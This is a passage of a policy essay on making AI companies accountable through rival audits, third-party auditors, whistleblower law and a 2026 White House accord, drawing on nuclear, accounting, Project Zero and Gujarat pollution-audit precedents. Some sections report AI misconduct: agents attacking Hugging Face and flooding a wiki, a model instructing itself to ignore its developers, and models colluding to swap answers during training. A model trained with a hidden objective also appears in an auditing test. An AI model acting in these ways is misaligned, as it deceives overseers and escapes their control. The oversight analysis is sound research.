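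The industry's record improved. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and around 90% by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor each year to fewer than one. These improvements were not all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators had strong financial reasons to keep plants running. INPO and the NRC also both missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

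INPO has lasted for more than four decades, and nuclear operators set up a similar body for the rest of the world after the Chernobyl disaster. Both grew out of accidents that had frightened the whole industry. Unless AI companies wait for a similar accident, they would have to agree to inspections without that pressure.

### Google's Project Zero, since 2014

Since 2014, a Google team called Project Zero has looked for security flaws in widely used products, including those of its competitors Apple and Microsoft, without being invited to. When it finds a flaw, it privately tells the maker and gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the flaw.

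The threat works because Google carries it out. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to fix it. Microsoft had asked Google to wait, and complained that the decision felt like a "gotcha" that hurt its customers. Google then added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that were about to release a fix. Since 2021 it has also usually waited 30 days after a fix before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

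*A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022) covers 376 flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported between 2019 and 2021. The companies whose products had the flaws had fixed 93% of them by the time of the review. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days in 2018. Google fixed 95% of the flaws in its own products within 90 days, while Apple fixed 87% of those in its products and Microsoft fixed 76%.

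These figures come from Google and cover only the flaws its team found. They show that companies fix most of the flaws Project Zero reports, but not that their software is safer overall. Microsoft and Apple have to fit their fixes into updates for whole operating systems, which may partly explain why they took longer. There is no comparison group, so nobody can tell how quickly the companies would have acted without a deadline.

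Competitors have also complained about how Google describes their flaws. In 2019 Google's Project Zero published an account of websites that had been hacking iPhones. Apple replied that Google had given the false impression of a mass attack. It said the hackers had used fewer than a dozen websites, aimed at the Uighur community, and that the attacks had lasted about two months, not the two years Google implied. Both companies had an interest in how serious the attacks sounded, but they agreed that the flaws were real and that Apple had fixed them.

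Microsoft has retaliated by scrutinising Google's products. In 2017 its researchers found a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser and criticised Google for making the source code of the fix public before most users had received it. The retaliation made both companies' products safer, because each company could examine the other's products and publish its findings without the other's consent.

Google pays for this work partly because flaws in Windows and iPhones endanger its own customers, who use Gmail and Chrome on those devices. Finding rivals' mistakes is also good publicity. Project Zero does not delay competitors' products, which makes its findings more credible than a complaint that would keep a rival off the market.

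### Which conditions AI companies meet

The four cases differ most in what the reviewers could see and in who could make the other company respond.

| | Access | Motive to report | Publication | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Released models through an API, with some filters relaxed | Research interest and reputation | Full reports by both companies | None |
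| Accounting peer review | Quality controls and a sample of audit files | Professional reputation, weakened by the reviewed firm choosing and paying the reviewer | An overall opinion | Weak: an oversight board that the profession funded, with the financial regulator in the background |
| INPO | Plants, staff and internal records | An accident at one plant would hurt every operator | Ratings stay secret, but executives and the insurer know them | Strong: the NRC can shut a plant, and the insurer can raise premiums |
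| Project Zero | Software that anyone can obtain | Google's customers depend on rivals' products | Automatic after a deadline | None, but customers and hackers read the findings |

AI companies already have the kind of access to each other's released models that Project Zero relies on. They don't have access like INPO's, which would mean letting a competitor's engineers walk around their offices and read internal test results. Developers can grant that kind of access when they want to, as Anthropic did for a METR team in October 2026, but METR doesn't sell a competing model.

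A disaster caused by one AI company's model would probably hurt all AI companies, as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear operator. But a smaller failure may help a company's rivals, because a business that loses faith in ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same day. Most electricity customers in 1979 could not change suppliers. AI developers also don't have to pay for each other's accidents, as nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. A similar law for AI would give each developer a reason to inspect the others, though it might also give them a reason to argue that a particular harm wasn't the model's fault.

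In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each let the other publicly describe its models' failures. They have since been more cautious with outsiders. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried that findings would reveal trade secrets. INPO's inspections of nuclear plants show that inspections can work without publication, but a regulator and an insurer learn what INPO's inspectors found. If AI companies kept rivals' findings from both the public and the government, they would not face the pressure that makes INPO's secrecy tolerable.

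Rival AI companies are furthest from meeting the enforcement condition. The American government can take a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's in 2026, but no official is required to act on what a competitor finds. Accounting firms reviewed each other under a similar arrangement before 2002, and the largest firms never failed a review.

Project Zero's method would be the easiest for AI companies to copy, because it needs neither a contract nor a regulator. A company could test each rival's newest model on the day it comes out, report any dangerous behaviour privately and publish after 90 days. But a model can do a lot of harm in that time, and its maker may not be able to fix it the way a programmer fixes a faulty line of code. Retraining a model to resist one jailbreak may leave it open to a slightly different one. If the flaw is still there on day 90, the tester could publish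 how often its attack succeeded but withhold the prompts, to warn customers without showing them how to repeat the attack.

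## Whether companies will report on one another

A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a competitor's model still has to decide whether to tell anyone. Google made that decision in advance for Project Zero by setting a deadline for publication. AI companies have made no such commitment to each other, and both proposals depend on whether they would report problems without one. Officials can rarely see that a developer has hidden a test result, or that an adviser is playing down a danger their employer knows about. They need someone who knows to tell them, and most of those people work for the developer, a competitor or a customer.

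### When silence pays

Suppose two AI companies regularly audit each other, and each finds faults that the other would like to hide. If they audited each other only once, each would gain by reporting the faults, because delaying a competitor's launch brings in customers. But they expect to audit each other again, and a company that reports its rival's faults this time risks having its own reported next time.

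The following numbers are purely illustrative. Reporting gains a company 3 once, then costs it 2 in every later period as the rival retaliates. How much the later losses matter depends on the company's discount factor, δ, which is what a loss of 1 in the next period is worth today. A company that expects to face the same rival for years has a factor close to 1, while one that badly needs money now has a lower one. The later losses add up to

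2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ / (1 − δ)

The company stays silent if this total is at least 3, which requires δ to be at least 3/5. For example, the losses total 2 when δ is 0.5, so the company reports, but they total 8 when δ is 0.8, so it stays silent.

AI developers release new models every few months, so retaliation would come soon and the discount factor is probably high. It would be much lower for a company that expected to automate AI research within a year and leave its competitors behind, since it would no longer care what they said about it.

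Several things change the result:

| Illustrative case | One-off gain from reporting | Cost in each later period | Silence holds if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two established rivals | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| The government pays a reward of 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| The reporter is a newcomer with few products to attack | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| An anonymous channel, with a one in four chance that the rival identifies the reporter | 3 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
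| Three companies all retaliate | 3 | 6 | 0.33 |

The government would have to offer large rewards to persuade patient companies to report. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later losses are worth 18, so the reward would have to add more than 15 to the original gain of 3. An anonymous channel costs less, but it works badly in a small industry because if only two companies have tested a model, the developer can easily guess which of them complained.

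Adding companies can make reporting more or less likely. If five rivals know about a fault, and each has a 20% chance of caring too little about the future to keep quiet, the chance that all five keep quiet is only 33%, compared with 80% for a single rival. But if the companies jointly punish any company that reports, as in the last row, even one that cares little about the future will hesitate.

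Companies can fall into staying silent about each other's faults without ever discussing it, which makes the silence hard to prosecute. But reporting every fault is also a stable outcome, because a company that expects its rival to report regardless gains nothing by holding back. A careful developer is harder to silence, because retaliation only hurts a company that has faults to expose.

### Favours between inspector and inspected

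Economists have studied a similar problem inside organisations. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a manager who hires an engineer to check a worker's output by sampling it for faults. If the engineer and the worker cannot make a private deal, the manager can pay the engineer a fixed wage and get an honest report, since the engineer would gain nothing by lying. If they can, the engineer can hide faults and share the benefit with the worker. In the simplest version of the model, where the manager never learns the true quality, this makes the engineer's reports worthless.

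The favours are rarely cash, because cash leaves evidence. Tirole mentions defence contractors that hire the civil servants who dealt with them, and can always claim they did so for their talent. When AI companies audit each other, the obvious favour is a lenient audit in return for another.

A rival has a stronger motive to report than Tirole's engineer, who gains nothing when the worker fails, but Tirole's remedies still apply. Long relationships make hidden deals easier to enforce, so he expects organisations to move supervisors around, hire outside consultants and use anonymous reviewers, as academic journals do. A referee could likewise assign AI auditors at random. Among six companies, a company harmed by a report would then audit the reporter only one time in five. If nobody else retaliated, the reporter's expected loss in the example would fall from 2 to 0.4 per period, and companies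 would stay silent only if their discount factor were at least 0.88.

A developer could also persuade a rival not to investigate at all, which would leave no incriminating findings in the rival's files. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment to stop monitoring. They find that the principal can ignore this kind of deal if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. By that reasoning, a government should worry less about rivals skipping a quick jailbreak test than a long laboratory study.

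Google and Microsoft once made a public truce of roughly this kind. Microsoft had complained about Google to the European Commission in 2011, and in 2016 the two companies agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other worldwide. The truce lapsed in 2021, and in 2024 Google complained to the Commission about Microsoft's licensing terms for cloud computing. Regulators lost two well-informed complainants for five years, but other companies kept complaining, and the Commission fined Google three times between 2017 and 2019.

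### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have long used amnesty to break up price-fixing cartels, because each member knows enough to convict the others. Since 1993 the United States has promised amnesty to the first member that confesses, even after an investigation has begun. Applications then surged, and many other countries copied the policy. For a time after the European Commission revised its own programme in 2006, about two-thirds of its successful cartel investigations began with a request for leniency.

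Those figures can't show whether leniency reduces the number of cartels, because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested this indirectly, using every American cartel charge over 20 years. If leniency makes cartels easier to catch, discoveries should jump when it begins. If it also discourages companies from forming new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. The data fitted both predictions. Laboratory experiments support the same conclusion, but the evidence from Europe is weaker, and some models show that leniency can increase the number of cartels, for instance because members expect lighter penalties.

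Leniency for the first company to confess works because each company fears that another will confess before it does. Suppose two AI companies have each released a model with the same dangerous flaw, each knows about the other's, and each faces a £100 million fine for concealing it. If neither confesses and officials have a 10% chance of finding out by themselves, each company's expected fine is £10 million. If one company thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will confess first, its expected fine for staying silent rises to £55 million. If it confesses first, it pays no fine.

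Amnesty would help with one of the most awkward cases for rival audits, in which the auditor keeps quiet because its own model has the same fault. But amnesty only works if companies would otherwise face a penalty. Companies generally have no legal duty to report a danger in a competitor's model, so a government would first have to create one. It would also have to decide how certain a company must be before the duty applies, since companies may otherwise report every odd result to avoid a fine.

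### Accusations made for profit

Companies also accuse competitors for their own advantage. In the early 1990s, American producers of ferrosilicon, an alloy used to make steel, complained that foreign competitors were selling it in the United States at unfairly low prices. The US International Trade Commission agreed that the imports were harming the American industry, and the government imposed duties on them. But several American producers had been fixing prices during part of the period the commission examined. Two later pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted a third. In 1999 the commission reversed its finding because it concluded that the producers had concealed the conspiracy from it. By then, the duties had protected them for about five years.

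American trade law already had safeguards against such abuse. Complainants must certify that their facts are accurate, and enough of the industry has to support the complaint. Officials send their own questionnaires, and the accused can reply. The safeguards failed in this case because officials relied on prices that the complainants had secretly distorted. The commission eventually used its power to reopen the case and corrected the mistake.

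American competition law would usually allow an AI company to make a weak but arguable safety complaint to the government about a rival, even if it welcomed the resulting delay. Companies are generally immune from competition law when they petition the government, even for selfish reasons. They lose this immunity if the petition is a sham. Under a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a petition is a sham only if no reasonable party could expect it to succeed and its real aim is to burden a competitor with the process.

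An AI regulator could punish companies that knowingly make false reports, but it would have to set the penalty carefully. Suppose a false accusation gains a company 3, and officials expose half of all liars. A penalty of 7 would deter lying, because the average penalty of 3.5 exceeds the gain. But if officials also mistake one honest reporter in ten for a liar, the expected gain from honest reporting falls from 3 to 2.3, and companies can then sustain silence at a discount factor of 0.53 instead of 0.60. Requiring evidence that others can reproduce, such as a referee in a rival audit, and penalizing only proven fabrication would be safer.

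### What AI companies share with each other

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry supports. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the member companies signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

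- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks

Under the agreement, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, among other things, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026. The Forum did not publish how many reports members had made, or whether any concerned a fault that another member was hiding.

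Companies can do most of this sharing without accusing a rival. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that warns its competitors about a new one protects the whole industry's reputation. The companies also share an interest in preventing model theft. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share what they knew about Chinese companies distilling their models. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* states that a copy made this way can reach 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power.

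The agreement is much less useful to government officials. Members' information stays among them unless they choose to pass it on. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes sharing with governments as voluntary and often informal, covering whatever both sides agree is useful. xAI and the Chinese developers are not part of the agreement, though the Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

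Closer cooperation may even make it easier for companies to keep quiet about one another. Felstead hopes that safety collaborations will reduce hostility between developers and give each a stake in the others' commitment to safety. That could well make them more careful, but companies that trust each other and meet regularly are also best able to keep each other's secrets. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, to launch by early 2027. By Tirole's reasoning, the body should not let the same people check each other for years.

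Competition law complicates such cooperation. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Less than a week earlier, OpenAI's policy chief had dismissed the need for an antitrust waiver. Sharing a jailbreak is very different from agreeing to slow down, but cautious lawyers may discourage both. By the time of the lawsuit, the Senate bill that would protect information sharing had become part of an annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal.

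### Complaints by customers

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that build someone else's general-purpose model into their own products have a formal right to complain to the EU's AI Office that a developer has broken the Act. The Act calls these companies downstream providers. They must set out the facts, the provisions they think the developer has breached, and their reasons. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

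Customers see things that officials don't, because they use a model every day for real work. Some also compete with the developer. Microsoft, for example, builds OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into its products while developing its own, so it could complain about either developer. But a small company that depends on one developer's model may fear that the developer would retaliate by cutting off access or offering worse terms. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish complaints, so outsiders can't easily tell how often companies use their right to complain.

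The complaint must also allege a breach of the Act. A customer who finds that a model has become much better at planning cyberattacks has something important to report but may not be able to name a rule its developer has broken.

### Accusations in public

AI companies have accused each other in public more readily than the model of mutual silence predicts, though mostly about a few subjects. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

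These accusations carried little risk of retaliation, because Anthropic does not sell its models in China and the Chinese companies it named had no private access to its test results. The accusations also supported Anthropic's case for limits on chip exports. They may be entirely accurate, but the evidence came from the accusers' own logs, which outsiders could not inspect. A regulator would have to ask for the logs before acting on the accusations.

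In July 2025, xAI launched its Grok 4 model without publishing a safety report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. xAI published a report about Grok 4 the next month. The criticism may have prompted it, or xAI may have planned to publish one anyway. Both researchers were criticising the lack of a report, which anyone could see, and neither revealed a hidden fault.

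Musk's example of a company that raised the alarm about Mythos was Amazon. Amazon is not a typical competitor, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic had also publicly warned about Mythos.

### How OpenAI's failures came to light

Victims and independent researchers revealed the most serious known failures of 2026. OpenAI did not know that its models had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later (Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026)). In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment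 disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

Competitors could hardly have reported either incident, because both began inside OpenAI, where rivals had no access. OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The article also points to a gap in the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of AI agents is not clearly either. A broader definition of a reportable incident would help, such as the one in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did.

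On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such behaviour, together with six more incidents. In one of them, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers during training. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain how the framework works. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks:

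| Track | When OpenAI promises to publish |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving other organisations | No fixed deadline, though OpenAI may issue an early notice |

An attack on another company, like the one on Hugging Face, would probably go on the track without a deadline. OpenAI plans to use third-party auditors for more complex cases, according to Curi. This would help if the auditors could publish on their own schedule. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them, but senior leaders reportedly kept quiet about the wiki.

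OpenAI also has to notice an incident before it can report it. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it had observed the six incidents in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October. If both accounts are right, OpenAI took months to find at least one of them.

The framework is voluntary and covers only OpenAI's own models. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, told Curi that such efforts are good but depend on the companies' goodwill, which he does not think is enough. Still, self-reporting could make reporting on rivals easier. A company that has already published its failures has less to fear from retaliation, and if every developer did the same, the threat of retaliation would be much less of a deterrent.

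### Employees who report their own company

Employees can often report faults that competitors and customers can't see, but they also have more to lose. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to its board about weak security. OpenAI denied this. Its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 2026, promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, though such a promise protects them most when someone outside the company can enforce it.

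California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws written to protect AI company employees who report dangers. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But an engineer in another department who discovers the same danger may not be protected.

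Other American laws cover particular cases. Since 2016, federal law has let people confidentially disclose trade secrets to the government to report a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those exceed $1 million. An employee could claim such a reward for revealing that a developer had misled its shareholders about a model's safety, but not for revealing only that the model was dangerous. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI employees nationwide who report security flaws or dangers to the public.

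The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff, including those who report breaches at another organisation they deal with through their work, which should include an engineer auditing a competitor's model. But it covers only breaches of the law. California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but only if their own company creates them. An engineer in California who finds a lawful but dangerous flaw in a rival's model could be protected by neither law, and might also breach a confidentiality agreement by reporting it. Before rival audits begin, a government could close this gap by protecting anyone who reports a serious danger they found while testing a model, whoever employs them.

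## Independent auditors and government testers compared with rivals

Unlike a rival, a third-party auditor has no model of its own to sell, so it gains nothing from delaying a developer's launch. But the developer is usually its client, and wanting to keep that client creates a different conflict of interest. For example, an auditor might make $200,000 a year from a developer and hope to keep the contract for ten years. If a harsh report makes the developer 30 percentage points more likely to switch auditors, writing it costs the auditor $600,000 on average.

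A hostile rival raises too many alarms, while an auditor who wants to please a client raises too few. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 models were unsafe. Suppose a lenient auditor raises an alarm about half of the unsafe models and 2% of the safe ones. A model it flags has a 74% chance of being unsafe, compared with 20% for a model the hostile rival flags. A model it approves has a 5.4% chance of being unsafe, compared with 1.8% for a model the rival doesn't flag. On these invented numbers, an official should take a paid auditor's alarm more seriously than a rival's, but should find the auditor's approval less reassuring than the absence of an alarm from the rival.

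### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to manage this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

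Under the rules, auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

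The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
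- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent college staff to backcheck some of the plants still using it. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

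The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, since 39% of the particle readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of that difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the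 regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits only where they expected the regulator to act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. The researchers also think the changes depended on each other. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable to auditors despite the backchecks.

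An AI company would be harder to audit than a textile plant. College staff could remeasure a chimney ten days later and expect a similar reading, but two competent teams can test the same model and honestly disagree. Few organisations could audit the largest AI models, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Paying for accuracy may also work less well on auditors who sincerely trust the client than it did in Gujarat, where many auditors were inventing numbers. In experiments by Moore and colleagues, the agents stayed biased even when they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

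### Paying auditors unless they miss something

Under another proposal, a third party would hold a bonus for each audit for, say, two years. The auditor would get the money unless someone found a serious fault in that time that the auditor should have caught.

The bonus might have to be very large. Suppose a careful audit costs $1 million more than a careless one and finds 90% of serious faults instead of 50%. Suppose also that one model in five has such a fault, and that half of the missed faults come to light within two years. A careless auditor would then lose the bonus 5% of the time and a careful one 1% of the time. Because carelessness raises the risk by only four percentage points, the bonus would have to be at least $25 million to justify spending the extra $1 million.

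Backchecks could make the required bonus much smaller. Officials could have developers secretly plant a fault in one of every five models sent to an auditor. A careless auditor would miss half of the planted faults, and a careful one would miss a tenth. If an auditor that missed a planted fault lost its bonuses for all five audits, a bonus of $2.5 million per audit would be enough.

Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model requests through an API, failed. Planted faults would therefore also show whether developers were giving auditors enough access.

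An auditor that loses money only for missed faults has a reason to report anything that might be a fault, so the scheme would have to penalise false alarms too. The bonus could also tempt auditors to hide their mistakes, because an auditor that discovered a missed danger a year after a release would lose the money if it told anyone. The scheme could let auditors keep part of the bonus if they were the first to report the mistake, as competition authorities spare the first cartel member to confess.

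Someone would also have to look for missed faults, and rivals are well suited to that. If an AI company could claim the forfeited bonus, it would have a reason to search a competitor's model after its release. It would have to prove that the fault existed, so exaggerating would be less useful than before a launch.

### A framework for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for third-party audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that could sell audits, such as Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the subject as well as experience of it.

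They want auditors to examine a whole company, because an accurate report on one model can give a false impression of the rest of the company. A developer might have a well-behaved chatbot and a much riskier internal model, or it might protect its product well but its training computers badly. An audit of ChatGPT alone would have revealed little about the agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing.

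The framework has four assurance levels. At the lowest, the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, and at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive it.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system through an API, with its filters on or off, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
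| 2: Moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings, safety records, past incidents, and staff from several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Several years | All models in full, their training data, and anything else the auditor asks to examine | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
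| 4: Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits, though METR makes no such claim.

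Large developers could easily afford these audits. A $5 million audit would be 0.025% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year. If six companies each paid $5 million a year into a central fund like Gujarat's, the fund would have $30 million a year, three times the budget of America's government testing centre. Finding enough qualified auditors and persuading developers to give them access would be harder than paying for the audits.

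The framework's rules on independence resemble those for accountants. Lead auditors may not own shares in the company they audit, and other team members must disclose any they own. People who move between auditors and developers, in either direction, should observe a cooling-off period. Payment must never depend on the audit's result, and from level 3 someone other than the audited company must pay. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards better payment models by the end of 2026, because letting companies choose their auditors has caused problems in other industries.

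Auditors should also avoid depending on one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, but according to the framework, AI may need a higher one because it has so few frontier developers. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its revenue from each.

The framework's list of possible auditors includes specialist non-profits, law and accounting firms, security testers and government bodies, but not rival developers. The framework also requires auditors to be free from commercial influence, which a competitor is not. But Brundage and colleagues welcome the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. These positions are consistent if an independent auditor treats a rival's results as evidence to check. Brundage and colleagues also suggest borrowing the "clean teams" used in company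 mergers. Members of these teams see another company's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could use them. This arrangement would suit a rival's testers too.

### The White House accord

Six companies promised in September 2026 to hire outside auditors. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), President Trump signed the accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The companies made four commitments:

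- to put strong internal safety controls in place
- to form an internal team to monitor safety
- to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
- to set up a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports

The commitments are voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". NPR noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) reported that investors and founders of AI companies in San Francisco welcomed the government's approach. They may have expected the accord to be only a small burden, or just have been relieved that it wasn't a law.

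A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and its vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot fine a company that breaks its promises. Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so the revolving door between industry and government also affects the body that oversees the auditors. The task force began work in October with a 120-day time limit and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

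In December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor, set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, and announce a plan and schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
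| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards, which they set themselves. A company could therefore choose an easy standard, meet it and receive a favourable report from an honest auditor. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the published list doesn't specify how deep their access should be.

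Each company is to hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. The published commitments include no random assignment of auditors, central payment, backchecks or pay for accuracy. But they do give outsiders something to check, since from 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor may see and who decides what the auditor can publish.

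The task force may leave more of this to the industry. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) says Clayton could let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers and must approve its rules. That body can fine brokers and ban them from the industry. An AI body without a law behind it would have only the powers its members gave it.

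### What a law would add

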